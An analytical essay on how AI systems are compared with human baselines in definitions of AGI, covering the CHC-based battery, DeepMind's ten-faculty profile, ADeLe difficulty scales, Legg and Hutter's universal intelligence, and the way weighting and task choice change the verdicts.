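*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the level of cognitive abilities. Dan Hendrycks also led the team behind MMLU, and co-author Kevin McGrew is a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. The paper adapts the theory's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10% each, so a score of 100% means AGI.

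| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
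| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain divides into narrower abilities with fixed weights. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and planning and adaptation are worth one each. Adaptation means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one point for adaptation. A third of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked.

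Hendrycks and colleagues define the battery by kinds of task, with a few examples, rather than by a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a system by hand using the best questions available at the time. They chose this design because companies can train on a published dataset, and because a system can master a dataset without having the ability it is meant to test. The drawback is that nobody can repeat the measurement exactly. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to arrive at different totals and leave readers to judge which are reasonable.

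### What would a person score?

The paper's main text reports no sample of people who took the battery. The "well-educated adult" describes what a full score would mean. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested dimension, which is a more demanding standard than having a degree.

Many graduates would probably lose points. The sample questions include an integral, a contest-style geometry problem and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Three points are for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of somebody typing on a keyboard, which few people could produce on request. GPT-5's 57% would be 71% of the human level if the typical well-educated adult scored 80%, but 60% if that adult scored 95%. Without human results, there is no way to choose between these figures.

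Some individual parts do have human averages. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a companion article co-written by one of the paper's co-authors, cites a human average of 88.9% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning test. GPT-5 scored 70.8% and the older GPT-4o 43.8%. GPT-5 also scored below the human average on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, with 59.7%. But human averages from separate studies describe different groups of people, and they don't show how any one person would do across all ten domains.

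The scores are also old. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, the latter from August 2025. Later models have improved greatly on some of the abilities GPT-5 lacked, as the ARC-AGI results show. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. According to the article, ordinary engineering should supply most of the missing points, and only memory storage is likely to need a breakthrough.

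### One zero among ten scores

An ordinary average lets a system make up for a missing ability by being strong elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati proposes replacing the average. His measure uses the generalised mean of the *n* domain scores *s*,

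M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

where a lower *p* gives more weight to the weakest scores. With *p* = 1 it is the ordinary mean, as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (His ordinary mean for GPT-5 is 58%, a point more than the ten domain scores support.)

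Much of the drop comes from the zero for memory storage. A zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, and GPT-5's geometric mean comes to 16%. If the zero counted as 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39%. If memory storage rose to 30%, the ordinary mean would rise by three points, to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise to about 54%. A stricter average should penalise a missing ability, but the size of the penalty here depends mostly on the value chosen to replace the zero.

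Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated tests to match. Within about a year the winning ARC-AGI-2 entry scored over 90%, but that does not show that AI was 90% of the way to general intelligence.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory is also disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count very long prompts or document search as long-term memory. They call them "capability contortions", workarounds that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* calls this rule arbitrary because writing out intermediate reasoning isn't treated as a workaround, even though it also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. GPT-5 took the test in a mode that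 sometimes reasons this way.

The objection is a good one and resembles the dispute over harnesses on ARC-AGI-3. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that such workarounds are expensive and break down on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, a memory test with a delay of several weeks would expose the weakness without any rule about tools. The post also argues, less convincingly, that the battery assumes a single, human-like mind and would wrongly fail a system made of four parts that are intelligent only in combination, but an evaluator could test the four parts together.

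### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's work on the problem began with *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper led by Meredith Ringel Morris. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists the paper's six levels: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a program can be superhuman at one task without being a superhuman AGI. The levels refer to percentiles of human performance, but a percentile is meaningful only when someone has chosen the tasks and tested people on them.

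Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris, set out in March 2026 how to do both. They criticise earlier efforts, the CHC-based battery among them, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking
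- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list covers only what a system can do, not how it does it.

The proposed test has three stages. First, the AI system does a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and in how hard people find them, and they should be private so that no model can have trained on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues don't name the country or countries the sample should represent. Third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with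 no overall score.

This avoids the problem of the single zero, because a failure in memory stays visible next to a success in reasoning. It also makes the human standard explicit. A system at the 70th percentile for attention did better than 70% of the people tested.

### How many people are above average at everything?

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the human sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

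These standards are harder to meet than they look. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in 11 would be above the median on all ten. The other ten adults would fall below the median on at least one faculty and, by the first description, have significant cognitive weaknesses. For the same reason, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat half the sample on each one but only about one person in 11 on all ten.

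So a system can fail the second standard and still be more able overall than most people. This matters to anyone who treats "above the median on all ten" as the point at which AI becomes as capable as a typical adult, though it doesn't make the profile a worse description.

The top standard also needs a large sample. With 100 people, one participant's score determines whether a system is at the 99th or 100th percentile. With 1,000 people, the standard error at the 99th percentile is about 0.3 percentage points. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's maximum partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

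### What is missing from the framework

The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and it reports no human baselines or AI results. Burnell and colleagues present the framework as a starting point and acknowledge its gaps. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of those that exist are public.

Burnell and colleagues also leave out some things that might belong. They want to report processing speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives it a tenth of the total score. They exclude creativity as a faculty because judgements of quality are subjective, though they test some of the abilities behind it. The first version does not cover touch or smell in detail, although both would be useful to a system that cooks.

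Some machine abilities have no human equivalent. A language model, for example, takes in text without seeing or hearing it, so Burnell and colleagues suggest that it should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Tools also make comparison difficult, because a model that can search the internet during a history test isn't relying on its memory. Burnell and colleagues would allow a system's built-in tools, while Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude them. A system that saves notes between conversations could therefore get very different memory scores under the two rules.

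The link to practical work is probably the least certain part. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, but they say researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance outside the laboratory. They don't offer the profile as a substitute for testing a system on the job it will do.

### The Kaggle contest

To fill the gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data science contests, invited the public to write tests for five of the faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for entries submitted between 17 March and 16 April 2026. Two entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each.

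The contest addressed the first stage of the plan but not the second. Entrants tried their tasks on a selection of leading AI models, and the announcement did not ask them to test people. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry in which models draw up employee shift schedules. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100 based on how its schedule compares with the best possible one, which a standard optimisation program calculates. The average score fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.2 over the three sizes.

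A computed best answer gives the scale a firm upper end and takes almost no effort to produce. But the published summary has no human score, so the test shows where models' planning breaks down but not whether it breaks down sooner than a person's. A manager working by hand might do far worse than 28.6 on the largest schedules.

GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the grand prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article, an opinion piece, also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI wrote another prizewinning entry, but offers no proof. If the complaints are true, they are a reason to check that entry's tasks carefully, though an AI could still write a good task.

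### A scale set by the world's population

Romero and colleagues want a human reference for tests that no person has taken. They define the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, *p*, who would answer it correctly:

L = −log_B(p)

B is the base of the scale, and each step up in level divides the share who succeed by B. With B = 10, a question that half the world could answer is at level 0.3. One that 2% could answer is at about 1.7, and one that a single person in a thousand could answer is at 3. (Another version of the formula in the same paper adds half a level, which would turn 1.7 into 2.2.)

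The levels belong to a set of 18 scales called ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, attention, metacognition and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model uses written descriptions of the levels to rate how much of each ability a question requires, from 0 to 5 or more. A physics problem might rate 3 for scientific knowledge and 1 for attention. Once the levels have a fixed meaning in human terms, researchers can use an AI system's results on any rated benchmark to compare it with people, without a new human study.

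To fix that meaning, Romero and colleagues collected about 800 text-only questions with known human success rates.

| Source | Questions | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 64 | 15-year-old students in 57 countries |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011 | 300 | Students aged about 9–10 and 13–14 |
| ICAR | 25 | Mostly online volunteers; average age 26 in the main sample |
| UK Biobank | 13 | 168,415 British adults, from a study of people aged 40–69 |
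| ReliabilityBench | 401 | 189 residents of the US and UK |

None of these groups resembles the world's population. Psychologists call the usual participants in their studies WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and norms based on them can make a question look easier than it is for most people. A larger sample doesn't by itself remove this bias. The main ICAR sample had nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries, but most were students, about three-quarters lived in the United States and 66% were female.

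Romero and colleagues therefore asked language models to correct for the difference. One PISA question gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute, *n*, to the length of his pace in metres, *P*: n/P = 140. Students had to find the walking speed of Bernard, whose paces are 0.80 metres long. The formula gives 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of students got it right. The model receives the question, that percentage and a description of the students, and estimates what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age, health and language. An estimate of 10% would put the question at level 1.

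### Estimating people nobody tested

The method's weak point is that the world figures come from a language model. To check how accurate such estimates are, Romero and colleagues gave five models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the students of one country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew. The last column of the table shows the error from using the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

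| Test | Average error of the five models | Error with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 points | not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 points | 12.9 points |

On ICAR, the models clearly helped, and the best one more than halved the error. On TIMSS, where the subgroups were countries, the best model was less than a point better than no adjustment, and three of the five were worse. The models' estimates were also worse at ranking the questions by difficulty, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the full results, compared with 0.83 for the subgroup rates.

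The correlation between estimates and results was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. For the second group, the estimates were almost useless for telling hard questions from easy ones. Romero and colleagues interpret this difference as sensitivity to cultural distance and recommend adjusting for it. It is a serious problem because the method is meant to supply figures for the people whom Western samples leave out.

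Even the TIMSS check was easier than the real task. It extrapolated from part of a sample of schoolchildren, all of known age, to the whole sample. Estimating the world rate means extrapolating from schoolchildren to everyone alive, including adults who never finished primary school, and no data exist to check the answer.

The models' disagreement gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the reference figures by 18 points on average and Grok 3's by 41, so the two models' estimates must differ by at least 23 points on average. If one model estimates that 50% of people would solve a question and another estimates 27%, the question's level is 0.3 by the first estimate and 0.57 by the second. Such differences matter more for hard questions, because going from 2% to 0.2% raises the level by one, and most models' errors are far larger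 than two points.

### Knowledge ahead of everything else

The original ADeLe scales assume a base of 10 for every ability. To test this, Romero and colleagues grouped the questions by the ability they demanded most and calculated the factor by which the estimated success rate fell from one level to the next. This base was about 32 for volume (roughly, how long a task takes to read and complete), 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition, 5.1 for knowledge and only 1.3 for spatial reasoning. If half of people succeed at one level, under 2% would succeed at the next level for volume, compared with about 40% for spatial reasoning. Reaching level 3 in volume is therefore a very different achievement, in human terms, from reaching level 3 in spatial reasoning.

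Romero and colleagues report that, with the scales adjusted, current AI systems compare better with people in knowledge than in the other dimensions. They state this in the introduction and devote the rest of the paper to the scales, so the paper is better evidence for the ordering than for the size of the lead. The finding is plausible because models train on far more text than anyone could read. It also fits GPT-5's scores on the CHC-based battery, which were 9 out of 10 for general knowledge, 4 for visual processing and 0 for storing new memories. The MMLU results are consistent with it too, since GPT-3 beat untrained online workers on that test in 2020.

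Some of the bases are poorly supported. The fitted line for atypicality (how unusual a task is) explains only 12% of the variation in average difficulty between levels, and the line for social cognition slopes the wrong way, probably because there were few hard examples. All the bases also depend on the models' guesses about the world.

### Three versions of the human

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Romero and colleagues |
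|---|---|---|---|
| The human standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Adults with at least upper secondary education | Everyone in the world |
| How results combine | Average of ten equal domains | Ten separate percentiles | Levels on 18 separate scales |
| Measured in AI | GPT-4 and GPT-5, graded by hand | Nothing yet | A general finding about knowledge |
| Measured in people | Averages on a few parts | Nothing yet | Success rates on about 800 existing questions |
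| Assumed or proposed | That a well-educated adult scores 100% | The tasks, the sample and the profiles | Success rates for the world |

Choosing a different human baseline could easily reverse a verdict on an AI system. Romero and colleagues point out that the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so its average may be easier for an AI system to reach than the average of healthy, educated adults. A system could outperform 60% of humanity in reasoning, fall below the median of adults who finished secondary school, and lose points against the ideal graduate in *A Definition of AGI*. All three results would be correct, and a headline could report any of them as how the system compares with "humans".

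Testing people on a complete battery would be expensive but affordable. If the CHC-based tasks took each person ten hours, testing 300 adults would take 3,000 hours. By comparison, having four people attempt each of 50 week-long tasks, as on METR's scale, would take 8,000 hours. Participants would have to return on another day for the memory tasks, and graders would have to score 300 people by hand, but the assumed score of 100% could then be replaced with a measured distribution of human scores.

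## Why results on separate tasks do not add up to a general baseline

The table compares the seven cases, with one leading result for each.

| Case | Tasks | People | Result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | One annotator | 5.1% error, against 4.94% for six combined networks | Counting, tracing a line, interpreting a scene |
| Atari | 57 games | One tester, two hours of practice per game | Agent57 ahead on all 57 | One network that can play every game |
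| GPQA Diamond | 198 science questions | Experts, each in their own field | About 70%, against 95.45% for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any one person's score across all the fields |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 135 small games | 458 members of the public | About 48% for the average tester on the public games; 62.7% or 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private ones, depending on the harness | Skills that take more than half an hour to learn |
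| METR | 228 tasks, mainly software, later extended | About four professionals per task | No human score; the best models reach about a working week | Most work that a program can't mark |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks | One professional per task | GPT-5.5 at least as good in 84.9% of comparisons | Physical work, teamwork, responsibility over months |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten cognitive domains | Nobody on the whole battery | GPT-5 at 57%, against an assumed human 100% | A measured human score |

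The results are in different units, such as error rates, hours and shares of comparisons won. The human results also come from different people, so they don't describe any one person or group. The networks of 2015 could only label photographs, whereas a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra can attempt most of these tests. But it is still compared with a composite of annotators, testers and specialists, much like the composite expert on GPQA.

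Researchers have given several reasons why nobody could turn results on separate tasks into a general baseline. A few of these arguments prove that a certain kind of baseline can't exist, while the others show only that a baseline would be hard to build.

### No list of tasks to sample from

A pollster can estimate the opinions of a whole country from about a thousand people by drawing them at random from a known population. A test of general capability would need a similar population of tasks. Nobody has a list of them, and it isn't clear how to write one, since an activity like cooking could count as one task or ten thousand.

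Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* children's book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Tasks for real benchmarks are not chosen much more systematically. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then dropped some for reasons that included licensing problems, awkward formats and too little room for programs to improve. ImageNet's categories come from an English-language database of word meanings. In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

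Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general capability, and that adding more tasks wouldn't help. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) similarly argues that narrow benchmarks, even in aggregate, can't characterise broader capabilities.

Benchmark designers choose tasks for convenience, so a margin of error calculated from the test applies only to more tasks of the same kind. Leaving out most tasks would not by itself be a problem, since a poll also leaves out almost everybody, but a representative sample has to be drawn from a list of the tasks people do. The US government database behind GDPval supplies at least a partial list for paid work. Someone would first have to make a list for everything else people do.

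### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

One way to avoid having to list the tasks is to include every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right.

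They include every environment whose behaviour a computer could describe, provided that the total reward can't exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, but no program much shorter than a long random string will reproduce that string, so its complexity is high. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much.

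The justification for the weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a longer formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. The weights reward agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

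The measure does rank simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best ones would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. A program shorter than the best one found so far may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will finish. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on a random sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. A related test, the C-Test, uses such a measure. It asks for missing letters in sequences and has given reasonable results with people.

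The choice of programming language is a more serious problem, because K, the length of the shortest program, depends on it. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This constant is negligible for a very long string, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

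Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, some valid choice of language puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a language gives most of the weight to an environment that gives no further reward to any agent that departs from the strategy. Another choice puts AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under the original weights, close to the minimum. They call the measure "entirely subjective". These languages are contrived, and according to the 2007 paper, switching between simple languages should make little difference for highly intelligent machines. But no one has found a principled way to choose the right language.

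Even with an agreed language, the weights favour environments unlike most human work. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. An environment resembling a hospital ward would need a far longer description, so it would hardly affect the score.

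Even universal intelligence, the most general measure available, has no human baseline. Legg and Hutter, who proposed it, expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but didn't know how they would do in complex ones, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

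Some critics told Legg and Hutter that the "no free lunch" theorems made universal intelligence impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains the best-known version for learning from examples. Every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen examples right across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, weighted equally.

Suppose a learner has to label three new photographs "yes" or "no", and all eight possible sets of correct answers are equally likely, whatever it saw in training. Any guess it makes will match one set completely, miss one completely, and partly match the other six, for an average of 1.5 correct labels out of 3. Its training can't raise that average.

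The crucial assumption is that all possible problems carry equal weight. Almost all of them are noise, with no pattern connecting old examples to new ones. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas real data usually compress well. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned to make useful predictions, although the data contained nothing resembling a picture. Problems from different fields evidently share enough simple structure for one learner to handle many of them.

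The theorems apply to people too. On an equally weighted collection of all possible problems, a person, a language model and a coin would each get half the answers right. A baseline on that collection would therefore be useless, but the theorems don't rule out a useful baseline on the problems that people actually meet. Legg and Hutter could reject the objection for the same reason, since their measure gives simple environments more weight. The theorems do mean that anyone who builds a general baseline has to choose how to weight the problems.

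### How the weights decide the verdict

Suppose an AI system does three times as well as people on one task, equally well on another and 0.4 times as well on a third.

| Summary of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.47 |
| Geometric mean | 1.06 |
| Minimum | 0.40 |

The system is 47% better than people by the arithmetic mean, 6% better by the geometric mean and 60% worse by the minimum. The arithmetic mean can also favor either side, depending on which results we divide by. If we divide the human results by the AI results instead, the ratios become 0.33, 1.0 and 2.5, and their mean of 1.28 makes people 28% better than the system. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, because reversing the ratios turns 1.06 into its reciprocal, 0.94, which still puts the system ahead.

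The geometric mean still depends on what counts as one task. Suppose the third task is visual work, and the designers split it into counting objects and reading clocks, with a ratio of 0.4 on each. The geometric mean of the four ratios is then 0.83, so the same system goes from slightly better than people to clearly worse.

The choice of unit also matters. If a model gets 98% of answers right and people get 96%, the model is 1.02 times as good measured by correct answers, but twice as good measured by mistakes, because it makes half as many. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

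Companies' definitions of AGI contain similar choices. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) quote a Microsoft description of AGI as AI that can match people at all tasks, and a Google definition that requires it to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. If the three tasks in the example were the whole test, the system would fail Microsoft's standard and pass Google's. Under OpenAI's definition, the result would depend on the first task's economic value. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a threshold of 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. His proposal specifies the weights, but it gives no weight to unpaid work such as caring for a relative.

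*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that anyone free to weight tasks however they like can bring a system's average down to its score on its worst task. By the same reasoning, they can raise it to its score on its best task. In the example, different weights could produce any average from 0.4 to 3.0, so no single verdict on an uneven system holds for every choice of weights.

If a system beats the human baseline on every task, it comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. For example, if its scores are 3.0, 1.5 and 1.1 times the human scores, any average of those ratios is above 1. Readers can check for this without an overall score if results are reported separately, as in Google DeepMind's profile of ten faculties. But the choice of tasks still matters, because a lead on every tested task doesn't guarantee a lead on the others.

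### Correlated abilities and uneven profiles

Human intelligence tests also depend on the choice of tasks, but the choice matters surprisingly little because people's abilities are correlated. A correlation measures how strongly two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, people who are one standard deviation above the mean on the first will be, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean on the second.

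Combining tests improves the prediction. Suppose every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. The average of ten tests then has a correlation of 0.67 with an eleventh ability that nobody tested. The averages of two different sets of ten tests, with no test in common, would have a correlation of 0.91, so they would rank people in nearly the same order. Psychologists therefore don't need a list of all mental tasks, because almost any varied selection gives a similar result.

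Whether this works for AI is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that reports evidence that language models' capabilities are interrelated. Nguyen and Fithian also found that one number summarised each model's ability on METR's tasks fairly well. But when Dhar and colleagues compared models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, the models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily have higher ratings. This is fairly weak evidence that the abilities are unrelated, because votes also depend on an answer's style.

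Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't solve the problem. Here are some invented scores:

| | Writing | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 20 |
| Average person | 50 | 80 |

The three models' scores on the two tests have a correlation of exactly 1, so we could predict a fourth model's counting score from its writing score. But all three models are above the average person in writing and far below in counting. We can use a strong correlation to judge which model is better, but not to determine whether any of them has reached human level.

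Models' results are uneven across tasks. GPT-5.5, for example, did well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. The human averages on different tests come from the same population, so a person's average result on several tests is a reasonable guide to how they will do on the others. A model can match the human average on some tests and score well above or below it on others.

Legg and Hutter also urged caution in 2007 because IQ tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for people but not for computers. They cite a 2003 program that could pass such tests but would have been next to useless at anything else.

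Dhar and colleagues doubt that we need a single underlying intelligence to explain why people who do well on one task tend to do well on others, since different tasks may draw on some of the same skills. The explanation hardly matters for predicting a person's results, as long as the pattern holds, but it matters when we apply the pattern to a machine, which may do the same tasks using different skills. A general baseline may still be possible, but a test for AI can't be as short as an IQ test until researchers know which AI results predict which others.

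### Tests as training targets

A published test also changes what developers work on. Raji and colleagues describe how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching through possible moves and neglect other approaches. They also report that Baidu cheated on ImageNet to support its marketing. When DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

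A test can overstate a model's general performance even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test and would also score 60% on the wider range of tasks that the test represents. Its developers spend six months improving it on similar questions. The test score rises to 90%, but performance on the wider range rises only to 65%. The test now overstates general performance by 25 points, however many questions it has. General capability mainly concerns tasks outside the test, which this kind of training improves least.

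The people who supplied the human baseline usually had no such preparation. They would probably improve too if they practised for six months, but then they would no longer represent ordinary people.

Keeping questions private and replacing the test regularly both help, but they have limits. Developers of ARC-AGI-2 systems could practise on puzzles that closely resembled the hidden ones, and every new test needs another group of people to take it. A designer who could keep producing unfamiliar tasks and pay people to do them would largely overcome these problems of secrecy and cost.

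### Work without an agreed score

Benchmarks mostly contain what Fletcher and Khan call "closed worlds", with clear questions and known ways to mark the answers, but much of what people do involves conflicting goals, missing information and unclear rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Models also did much worse on METR's judgement tasks than on software tasks.

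Leaving out tasks that have no agreed score limits what even a perfect test can show. Suppose 70% of all tasks have an agreed score, and an AI system matches people on 80% of those. Overall, it would match people on 56% of tasks (0.7 × 0.8) if it failed every task without an agreed score, and on 86% if it succeeded on all of them. More testing on the tasks with agreed scores would not narrow that range. If AI systems do much worse on tasks without an agreed score, the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

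Some of this work could be scored if researchers waited long enough. The effects of a doctor's treatment plan, for example, may take years to appear. But competent people may never agree on which version of a eulogy or a school's mobile phone policy is better. Researchers can still collect blind preferences, as GDPval does, though a different group of judges might reverse the result. Researchers can therefore compare nearly any work that someone can inspect, but some of it has no correct score.

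### Whether people are general

Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't define general intelligence formally. People do badly at some tasks that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, and much of what they do well reflects the surroundings and culture they grew up in. They also differ greatly from one another.

A human baseline only needs to describe how well particular people did particular tasks, so it doesn't require people to be general in a formal sense. Comparing a system with people is often more useful than comparing it with an ideal mind. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator, for example, wants to know how the system compares with translators.

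Majumdar defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how likely each task is to come up, a way of scoring them and a limit on resources. The paper states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but its proof establishes a weaker claim. If the standard is success on 95% of tasks, replacing slightly more than 5% of the mix with tasks the system fails will always make it fall short. A system that succeeded on every task in the original mix would still pass if only 4% of the mix changed. So a small change need not invalidate a general baseline, though a system just above the threshold could easily fall below it.

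The paper also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This follows from a standard result that applies to nearly any question about what a program will do. Evaluators can still, however, test a system on a sample of tasks and report a margin of error, which is all that a human baseline requires.

### Whether a broad enough sample would do

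Dhar and colleagues are more optimistic. They want to stop asking whether a model is intelligent and measure its generality instead, which they define as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_(t∼Q)[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. The definition assumes nothing about what happens inside the model, so it largely avoids the objection that a human intelligence test may measure something different in a machine than in a person.

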